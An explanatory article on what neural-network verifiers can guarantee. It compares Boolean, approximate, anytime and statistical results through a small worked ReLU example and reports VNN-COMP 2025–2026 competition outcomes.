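# What a neural-network verifier can guarantee: Boolean, approximate, anytime and statistical results

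## The question put to a verifier and the four kinds of answer

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Such programs are needed because engineers build a network by adjusting a large collection of numbers until it does well on a set of examples, rather than by writing rules, and nobody can read from those numbers what the network will do on an input outside those examples. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from red traffic light to green.

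Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right result. Nobody can do the same for an image classifier, because there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Researchers can instead prove particular properties that a good network ought to have. Since 2020 they have compared their tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen of these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

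Some verifiers answer yes or no. Others return a limit on how large an output can get, a pair of limits that move toward the true value, or a claim inferred from random samples. These results mean different things and are easy to confuse.

### The verification query

A neural network is a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. It takes n numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns m numbers, such as a score for each label. It computes these in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum u. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at zero, so a network built from ReLUs is also piecewise linear, with a great many pieces.

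Here is a network small enough to work by hand:

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1.

The example network's two ReLUs are the first layer of the running example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who feed their outputs into further layers instead of just adding them. Suppose s is a danger score and the requirement is s(x) ≤ T for a chosen limit T.

Whether the requirement holds depends on the largest value that s takes on the square. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, since each ReLU contributes either its argument or nothing, whichever is more. With a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the sum a + b is 2x₁, and so

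s(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁).

None of the four terms can exceed 2 on the square, and s(1, 0) = 1 + 1 = 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, and s reaches it everywhere on the right-hand edge, where x₁ = 1. The requirement holds for T = 2.5 but fails for T = 1.9 and, by 0.001, for T = 1.999.

A verification query gives the verifier a network, an input region, and a requirement on the outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang express the last two as a precondition and a postcondition, so the claim to prove is "for every x, if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition". A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the requirement, such as the point (1, 0) when T = 1.9.

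Real queries often have the same form as s(x) ≤ T. Albarghouthi retells one that Katz and colleagues posed in 2017 about a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The input region contains the situations in which the aircraft is fast and an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. In all of these situations, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

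The standard file format for queries, VNN-LIB, describes the counterexample rather than the requirement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. For the example network, the file would assert that x lies in the square and that s(x) > T, so "unsatisfiable" would mean that the requirement holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the person who writes the query has to negate the requirement by hand. Someone who forgot to do so and asserted s(x) ≤ 2.5 would get the result "satisfiable" and might wrongly conclude that the network violates the requirement.

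### Local robustness

Most of the research concerns one type of query. Take an input x whose correct label y is known, and allow every coordinate to change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x if its answer never changes:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y.

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, and argmax gives the label with the highest score. Other distance measures also work. In Albarghouthi's example, x is a 28 × 28 grayscale image of a handwritten 7, with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. He says the property is popular because it is generic and because networks are notoriously fragile. Posing the query requires one correctly labelled image but no definition of what a 7 looks like.

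Robustness, like s(x) ≤ T, can be written as a bound on a single number. Let g(x′) be the score of the correct label minus the best score among the others. Ties aside, the network is robust exactly when g ≥ 0 everywhere on the region. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write the general query as g ≥ 0 for every input in a box, and note that g can usually be treated as part of the network. For the example network, g(x) = T − s(x). So a method that bounds a single output number on a region can handle a large family of requirements.

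The requirement is easy to write down incorrectly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines local robustness by a formula that reads, in effect, "for every x in the region there is a label l that scores at least as high as every other label". Every network satisfies this formula, because some label scores highest at every input. The survey's explanation in words puts the quantifiers in the intended order, so that a single label l must score highest at every x in the region. This still differs from the definition above, since it requires only that the label be the same throughout and would pass a network that is consistently wrong. Albarghouthi thinks that specifying the right property is harder than verifying it.

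### What tests leave open

A tester checking s(x) ≤ 1.999 might divide the square into a million equal cells, a thousand along each side, and run the network at the centre of each. The rightmost centres have x₁ = 0.999, and the largest output at any centre is 1.998, so every test passes. The requirement is still false, but all the inputs that break it have x₁ above 0.999, between the last column of tests and the edge of the square.

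A finer grid would catch this failure but miss a narrower one. Huang and colleagues point out that an input region contains a very large and potentially infinite number of inputs, which no practical algorithm can check one by one. For an image of 784 pixels, even a coarse grid with two brightness levels per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, about 10²³⁶, which is far too many to test. Testing can therefore refute the requirement with a single failure, but cannot establish it with any number of passes.

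The million tests alone do not bound s at the points between them. The tester can prove, however, that s changes by at most 2h when neither coordinate moves by more than h, because each of the four terms in the formula for s changes by at most that much. Every point of the square lies within 0.001 of some centre in each coordinate, so s never exceeds 1.998 + 0.002 = 2. With this bound, the same million runs prove the requirement for T = 2.5. They do not settle T = 1.999, but they show that the maximum of s lies between 1.998 and 2.

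*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise distinguishes formal verification, which gives formal guarantees, from testing and simulation, which do not. The report adds that verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, for which nobody has a formula.

### Soundness and completeness

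Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if every proof it produces is valid and every counterexample is genuine. An unsound verifier may claim to have proved s(x) ≤ 1.9 even though this bound is false. They call a verifier complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for s(x) ≤ 2.5 even though s(x) stays well below 2.5.

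Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" to every query never makes a false report. Completeness takes far more computation, and its definition sets no time limit. Huang and colleagues note that verification can be NP-hard even for simple requirements on inputs and outputs, so no known method keeps running time manageable on all queries as networks grow. A complete verifier will therefore run out of time on some queries that it would eventually have settled, which leaves the user no better informed than an answer of "unknown" would.

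The scoring at VNN-COMP suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, give none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deduct 150 for an incorrect result.

Authors define soundness and completeness slightly differently. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "false". A tool that reports a spurious counterexample is therefore incomplete by their definition, but unsound by that of Boetius and colleagues, which covers both proofs and counterexamples. This wider sense of "sound" is more useful to someone who has to act on either result.

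### The fourfold classification

Most surveys sort verifiers by how they work. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), for instance, groups methods by the ideas they borrow from reachability analysis, optimisation and search. The survey by Huang and colleagues, revised in 2020, instead sorts verifiers by what the user gets from them. It does so twice, with one set of names in section 2.2 and another in section 4.

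| Name in section 2.2 | Name in section 4 | Form of statement about the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean guarantee | Deterministic | "s(x) ≤ 2.5 for every x in the square", or "s(x) ≤ 1.9 fails at (1, 0)" |
| Approximate guarantee | One-sided | "The maximum of s is at most U", or "the maximum of s is at least L" |
| Anytime approximate guarantee | Converging bounds | "The maximum of s lies between L and U", with L and U drawing closer as the computation goes on |
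| Statistical guarantee | Statistical | "With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from distribution D have s(x) > T" |

The names in the first two columns correspond row by row but emphasize different things. For example, "Boolean" refers to the two possible results, while "deterministic" refers to the constraint solvers behind many of these tools, which return either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

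In the second row, the approximate guarantees of section 2.2 are sets and the one-sided guarantees of section 4 are numbers. An over-approximation is a set that includes every value the network can produce on the region. An under-approximation contains only values the network can produce, but may not contain all of them. On the square, s takes exactly the values from 0 to 2, so the interval from 0 to 2.4 is an over-approximation. It gives the bound U = 2.4, which proves the requirement for T = 2.5. The interval from 0 to 1.95 is an under-approximation and gives L = 1.95, which refutes the requirement for T = 1.9 but leaves T = 1.999 open. A one-sided bound can be correct and still useless. For example, U = 3 doesn't settle whether the requirement holds for T = 2.5, where it does, or for T = 1.9, where it doesn't. A user who has only this bound can't tell whether the network violates the requirement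 or the bound is too loose to prove it.

Anytime guarantees avoid this problem by tightening both a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the true maximum. The user can stop as soon as U is at or below T, which proves the requirement, or L is above T, which refutes it. How long that takes depends on how close T is to the true maximum. If the maximum is 2, fairly crude bounds are enough for T = 2.5, but for T = 1.999 the lower bound has to rise above 1.999. If T is exactly 2 and U approaches 2 without reaching it, the query is never settled, even though the user soon knows the maximum to more decimal places than needed.

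Statistical guarantees need two numbers that the other kinds do not. The error tolerance ε is the largest error the claim allows. The confidence 1 − δ is the long-run rate at which the procedure yields a true claim. The guarantees also need a distribution D from which to draw inputs, and the claim applies only to inputs from D.

The survey describes this last kind, the statistical guarantee, in two ways that do not quite agree. Section 2.2 describes it as an error tolerance on a claim, while Section 4 says it "quantifies the probability that a property holds". Taken literally, the second description makes little sense for a fixed network, because the property either holds or does not. For example, the claim that s(x) ≤ 1.9 on the whole square is false. The phrase could mean the fraction of inputs that meet the requirement or the confidence one may place in the procedure. These are different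 quantities, and the confusion between them extends well beyond this survey.

### The quantity and its support

Verifiers differ in what they report and, separately, in what supports the report. A verifier can report a yes or a no, a worst-case value such as the maximum of s, or a probability. The probability of most interest is the violation probability, the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the requirement. The support can be a proof that covers the whole region or a random sample.

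A violation probability can sometimes be bounded without sampling, and such a bound needs no confidence level. For example, let x be uniformly distributed over the square and let T = 1.9. Since s(x) is never more than x₁ + 1, an input can break the requirement only if x₁ > 0.9, and such inputs make up 5% of the square. Since s(x) is never less than 2x₁, every input with x₁ > 0.95 does break it, and those make up 2.5%. The violation probability therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

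Boetius and colleagues automate this type of reasoning for larger networks. Their algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on a probability and tightens them step by step, and the bounds hold with certainty. They contrast such sound algorithms with "probably sound" ones, which are faster but return a valid result only with a chosen probability, and they argue that high-risk uses need sound ones. One of their test cases is a fairness requirement on a network that makes hiring or credit decisions. The probability of a yes for disadvantaged applicants, divided by that for advantaged applicants, must be at least some threshold, commonly 0.8. Because this requirement is about probabilities, proving it does not establish a guarantee for every applicant.

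A worst-case value can also rest on a sample. Huang and colleagues classify as statistical a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on the size of change needed to fool a network. The method samples how steeply the network's output varies near an input and extrapolates to the steepest slope. They cite Ian Goodfellow's objection that the score is only a statistical approximation of a lower bound, so the true value may be lower. The score has the same unit as a proved bound, so a user who sees only the number can't tell which of the two it is.

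Sampling can also prove that a requirement fails. If one of the sampled inputs is (0.975, 0), the network's output there is 1.95, so the maximum is at least 1.95 and the requirement fails for T = 1.9. We can still only infer how the network behaves on inputs that weren't sampled.

The choice of which quantity to ask for makes a large practical difference. The Boolean result is no for both T = 1.9 and T = 1.999, but under the uniform distribution at least one input in 40 breaks the requirement at T = 1.9, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 at T = 1.999. Whether the rare failures matter depends on who or what chooses the inputs. An adversary will choose inputs at the right-hand edge, so the small probability under the uniform distribution offers no protection.

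Huang and colleagues say that the first three kinds of guarantee all need a mathematical proof, and they introduce the statistical kind for cases where a proof is hard to get. This is a fair account of why people resort to sampling, but it understates what sampling can offer, because a sampling bound is itself a theorem. If inputs are drawn independently from D, a procedure that draws enough of them will issue a false claim in at most a fraction δ of its runs, whatever the network. However, the theorem is about the procedure, and the user has the result of one run on one network. The user cannot tell from that result whether the run is one that issued a false claim, or from the theorem whether the system will meet inputs from D once it is in use.

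## Boolean guarantees: a proof or a counterexample

A Boolean verifier settles a query either by finding a counterexample or by proving that the region contains none. It can't check the inputs one at a time, so it has to rule them out in large groups.

### The query as a constraint problem

The verifier first rewrites the network's computation as a list of conditions on unknown numbers. For the example network, the conditions are:

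- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ = max(0, u₁) and y₂ = max(0, u₂)
- y₁ + y₂ > T

The last line negates the requirement. Numbers that meet all the conditions describe a real run of the network in which the danger score exceeds T, so (x₁, x₂) is a counterexample. If no numbers meet them, the problem is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds.

Solvers for linear constraints generally work with ≤ and ≥, not strict inequalities. Replacing s > T with s ≥ T changes the answer when T = 2, because s reaches 2 but never exceeds it. A tool can avoid the problem by computing the maximum of s and comparing it with T.

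All of these conditions are linear except the two with a max. If they were all linear, the verifier could use a linear programming solver, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints and works well with thousands of them. The max conditions prevent this because the graph of a ReLU bends at zero.

### One ReLU with a binary variable

Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose we know that u always lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it. Then the following conditions encode y = max(0, u), using one extra variable z:

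y ≥ 0, y ≥ u, y ≤ h·z, y ≤ u − l·(1 − z), z = 0 or 1.

If z = 1, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ u. Since y ≥ u as well, y = u, and y ≥ 0 then gives u ≥ 0. If z = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0 as well, y = 0, and y ≥ u then gives u ≤ 0. So z records the ReLU's phase, which is active when the unit passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero.

In the example network, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so l = −2 and h = 2. z must be a whole number because if it were 0.75 for both units, the inequalities would allow y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 at the point (1, 0), giving a score of 3 that the network never produces.

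The choice of l and h matters too. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting every z take fractional values, then force them to 0 or 1 a few at a time. With l = −10 and h = 10, which are valid but loose, the fractional version allows scores up to 11 instead of 3, and on a large network the solver would have to force far more of the z values. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they can produce false proofs. For example, setting h = 0.9 for both units would cap the score at 1.8 and falsely prove s(x) ≤ 1.9. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, uses a mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks after computing tight bounds for each unit by other means.

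### The example, case by case

The example network has two ReLUs, so it has four combinations of phases. The network is linear within each combination, so a linear programming solver can find the exact maximum there.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Part of the square | s(x) there | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
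| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the whole square, and s is at most 2 in each of them, which proves the requirement for T = 2.5. This proof needs all four rows. For T = 1.9, the solver can stop in the first row and return the counterexample (1, 0), where s = 2. A different solver might return (1, 1), which is equally correct.

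A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ rows, but many may be empty. If we shrink the region to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, neither sum is ever negative, so both ReLUs are always active and only the first row is left. A ReLU whose phase never changes on the region is called stable, and the solver has to split only the unstable ones.

One can easily make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. For example, if a unit's sum u always lies between 1 and 3, one can replace its output with 2 + ReLU(u − 2) − ReLU(2 − u), which always equals u but contains two unstable ReLUs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen based a VNN-COMP benchmark, Relusplitter, on this idea, using a program that turns stable units into unstable ones.

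### Splitting only when needed

Guy Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) avoids most of the splitting. Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic statements can be true. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment of numbers and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and repairs the mismatch later.

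In a simplified run for T = 1.9, the solver starts with every number at zero. This violates y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.9, so it raises y₁ to 1.9. But y₁ no longer matches u₁, which is still 0, so the solver raises u₁ to 1.9 by moving the input to (1, 0.9). This makes u₂ = 0.1 while y₂ is still 0, so it raises y₂ to 0.1, and all the constraints hold. The network's output at (1, 0.9) is 2, so the solver has found a counterexample without splitting either ReLU.

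For T = 2.5 the repairs can cycle indefinitely, because there is no solution to find. The solver then splits the first ReLU into its two phases. In the inactive phase y₁ = 0, and y₂ never exceeds 2 because u₂ doesn't. The total can't reach 2.5, so the solver doesn't have to split the second ReLU in this branch. In the active phase it does split the second ReLU and finds a maximum total of 2 in both cases, so it examines three cases instead of four.

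The saving is small here but can be very large in bigger networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, says Reluplex is efficient in practice because many ReLUs never need splitting, although some splits may be needed to guarantee that the solver stops.

Later SMT-based tools also learn from failed branches, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. The contradiction in the inactive branch above depended only on the phase of the first ReLU, so the solver can record that this ReLU must be active. That record eliminates half of all phase combinations. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines clause learning with numerical bounds on what each branch can output. Most leading tools now work mainly with such bounds, in an approach called branch and bound.

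### NP-completeness and running time

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, and that a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for solving every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The first half follows from the table above. Given a phase for each ReLU, a single linear program determines whether that combination contains a counterexample.

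For the second half, one can translate 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a verification query. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With true as 1 and false as 0, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such term per clause outputs 0 exactly when every clause holds.

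The network's inputs could also be fractions, so a second output excludes them. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero for every variable leaves only 0 (false) and 1 (true). A verifier that answered all such queries quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, every complete verifier therefore has some queries on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. This worst-case result predicts little about a particular query. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark has 100 queries on networks with a single hidden layer, made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 queries in 2026, with an average time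 limit of about 100 seconds per query.

The benchmark also shows that proving no counterexample exists can be much harder than finding one. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but no proofs for the 50 unsatisfiable ones. A counterexample is short evidence that a requirement fails, and one exists whenever it does fail, but nobody knows of a similarly short kind of evidence that exists whenever a requirement holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

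### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system in the previous section's query about a distant intruder. The prototype consists of 45 networks. Each has five inputs that describe the two aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, five outputs that score the possible manoeuvres, and about 13,000 parameters. *Reluplex* describes these networks as an order of magnitude larger than those earlier techniques could analyse.

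The version that became a standard benchmark checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. It is remarkable that so many finished, since 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of phases.

In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which all three tools used. But Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that nnenum also settled all 186 in 2025 on a machine without one. Better algorithms must account for much of the rest.

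### Checking the two answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. For the input (1, 0), this takes two additions and shows that the score is 2. The check is valid even if the solver that found the input has bugs or a person guessed it.

If a solver returns only "holds", the user has nothing to check and must trust that it covered every case correctly. For example, the developers of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but each of its 1,947 proofs in the main track still depends on that code being correct. Some solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

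The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim that the requirement fails if the tool making it provides a valid counterexample, and otherwise they accept the proof. A tool that gives a false proof is therefore not penalised unless someone finds a counterexample.

This makes some results difficult to interpret. In 2026, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 queries in a robustness benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers it proved only 35 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed nearly all queries with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that the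 benchmark may not expose unsound tools, so ACT's score could be due to either a breakthrough or a bug.

In 2025, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs on 200 queries and no penalties. α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples on the same queries. Together these make 219 results, so the organisers had credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least 19 queries. When they rescored the results with a small numerical tolerance, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

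Some tools use "unsatisfiable" for something weaker than a proof. SobolBox samples the region, then searches from the most promising samples for the largest and smallest outputs. It reports "unsatisfiable" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On the example network, this method would presumably find a range from 0 to 2 and correctly report that s(x) ≤ 2.5 holds. But it would report the same if the network had a narrow spike above 2.5 that the search missed. Readers therefore need to know how a tool reached "unsatisfiable" to tell whether the result is a proof.

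### What a timeout leaves behind

Suppose a solver working on s(x) ≤ 2.5 has ruled out three of the four rows in the table when its time runs out. It reports "timeout", as it would if it had ruled out none. Even if the user could see the results for the three finished rows, those results would not limit s in the fourth. The solver would also report "timeout" if it ran out of time on T = 1.999, where the requirement fails.

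The 2026 results don't support a general rule that a timeout is weak evidence for the requirement, even though many counterexamples turn up quickly. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, PyRAT left 31 of the 194 queries unanswered, and α,β-CROWN proved that the requirement held in all 31. SoundnessBench is a set of 60 queries whose designers hid some counterexamples where standard attacks tend to miss them. On this benchmark, the tool CORA produced 14 proofs and left the other 46 queries unanswered, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of those. How to interpret an unanswered query therefore depends on where the query came from, which the tool's output doesn't show.

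Timeouts also make networks harder to compare. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 robustness queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out. For one CIFAR-10 network, the tool proved robustness on 66.0% of the test images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, it proved robustness on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second. Because these ranges overlap, the second network may well be more robust even though the tool proved robustness on fewer images.

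### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries and six extended ones with 245. A benchmark went into the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The organisers ran all tools on rented machines of equal cost and stopped each run at a time limit set by the benchmark's designer. They scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 queries the same weight as one with 1,080.

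A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers out of 1,080 on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but its 86 wrong answers took its total below zero. A tool still gains points on average by making an unproved claim that is more than 93.75% likely to be right, and a false "holds" may never be discovered. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than it seems.

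α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the regular queries correctly (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%) and PyRAT 2,679 (79%). The gap to simple methods is smaller than one might expect. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without any splitting, solved 1,551 (46%). The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight benchmarks, ordered by network size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proofs, 2026 | Counterexamples, 2026 | Not solved, 2026 | Solved in 2025 |
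|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 125 of 200 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 | 153 of 180 |
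| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about the largest network, where some of the queries change only a single pixel. It left 77 queries unsettled on vision transformers roughly two thousand times smaller, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The drone controller has only 275 parameters, yet just two tools proved anything about it. Benchmark designers also made the vision transformer and CIFAR-100 sets harder by removing queries that a basic method could prove. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a verifier would settle an engineer's own queries.

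Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 come from five image-classification benchmarks: the four in the table that have unsolved queries and Kaulen's set of hard instances.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the regular queries. Its share was lower in 2026, mostly because the participants voted the vision transformers and several other difficult benchmarks into the regular track. On the 16 benchmarks common to both years, some of them with new queries, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%, mostly because of gains on CIFAR-100.

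Wrong answers are much harder to compare between 2025 and 2026. In the regular track, the organisers counted 62 in 2025 under their strict check, or 495 with a small tolerance, and 1,135 in 2026. Of these 1,135, 955 came from Agate, a new tool whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it returned. So the 2026 wrong answers are largely invalid counterexamples and may include few false proofs. NeuralSAT went from 5 wrong answers in 2025 (17 with the tolerance) to 94 in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. The cause may be a change in how the organisers ran the tool or checked its answers.

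### Counterexamples outside the intended inputs

A counterexample can be valid for the query but use an input that the system never receives. Suppose the sensor that supplies x₁ never reports more than 0.8. Then s never exceeds 1.8 in use, so s(x) ≤ 1.9 always holds there. The solver's counterexample (1, 0) is still valid because the square includes inputs that the sensor can't produce. The engineer should narrow the region to x₁ ≤ 0.8 and run the verifier again.

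If the input region is too wide, the verifier can return counterexamples at inputs that don't matter, but a proof still covers all the inputs that do. If the region is too narrow, every counterexample is relevant, but a proof leaves out some of the inputs that matter.

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks have regions wider than the set of inputs their designers care about. MetaRoom concerns image classifiers on a robot whose camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The pixels all change together as the camera moves along one line, but the query takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and lets all 5,376 values vary independently. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no camera position would give, with one pixel from the start of the movement and another from the end. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to six of the 100 queries. An engineer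 could check whether they matter by running the network on images from many positions along the line. The 93 proofs don't need this check if the pixel ranges are right.

The sentence classifiers in safeNLP are a harder case. One of them is meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rephrased each such question in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box around these lists as the input region. Most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each is a list of 30 numbers that nobody can read as a sentence. The box may also leave out rephrasings that the designers didn't think of. So neither a proof nor a counterexample settles whether a user could phrase the question in a way the classifier misses.

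One remedy is to place a second network in front of the one under test. In the benchmark on distribution shifts, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the input region is a set of settings for this generator. Six tools solved all 72 queries in 2026, finding eight counterexamples. Each counterexample corresponds to an image, so a person can judge whether the digit is still legible. The 64 proofs cover every image the generator produces from the permitted settings, but these images may differ from the slanted digits people write.

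## Approximate guarantees: bounds from one side

A Boolean verifier must account for every combination of ReLU phases before it can report a proof. An approximate verifier avoids this by enclosing the outputs in an over-approximation or collecting some of them in an under-approximation. Both usually take much less computation than an exact answer, but each can settle a query in only one direction.

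### What each set can settle

The safe set is the set of outputs that the requirement allows. For s(x) ≤ T, it contains every number up to T. Comparing the safe set with an approximation has four possible outcomes.

| Approximation | Position | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | Inside the safe set | The requirement holds | "s lies between 0 and 3" proves T = 3.5 |
| Over-approximation | Partly outside | None | "s lies between 0 and 3" leaves T = 2.5 open |
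| Under-approximation | Partly outside | The requirement fails | "s reaches 1.95" refutes T = 1.9 |
| Under-approximation | Inside the safe set | None | "s reaches 1.95" leaves T = 1.999 open |

Where an over-approximation allows no conclusion, a verifier just reports "unknown", as Wu, Liu and colleagues explain in *DualApp* (2022).

### Interval propagation

The simplest way to get an over-approximation is interval propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit might take, layer by layer, starting from the ranges of the inputs. A weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom, and lowest in the opposite case. A ReLU then turns a range from l to h into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, h).

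In the example network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and their sum lies between 0 and 4. Interval propagation thus proves s(x) ≤ 4, but this bound is too loose to show that the requirement holds for T = 2.5, although it does.

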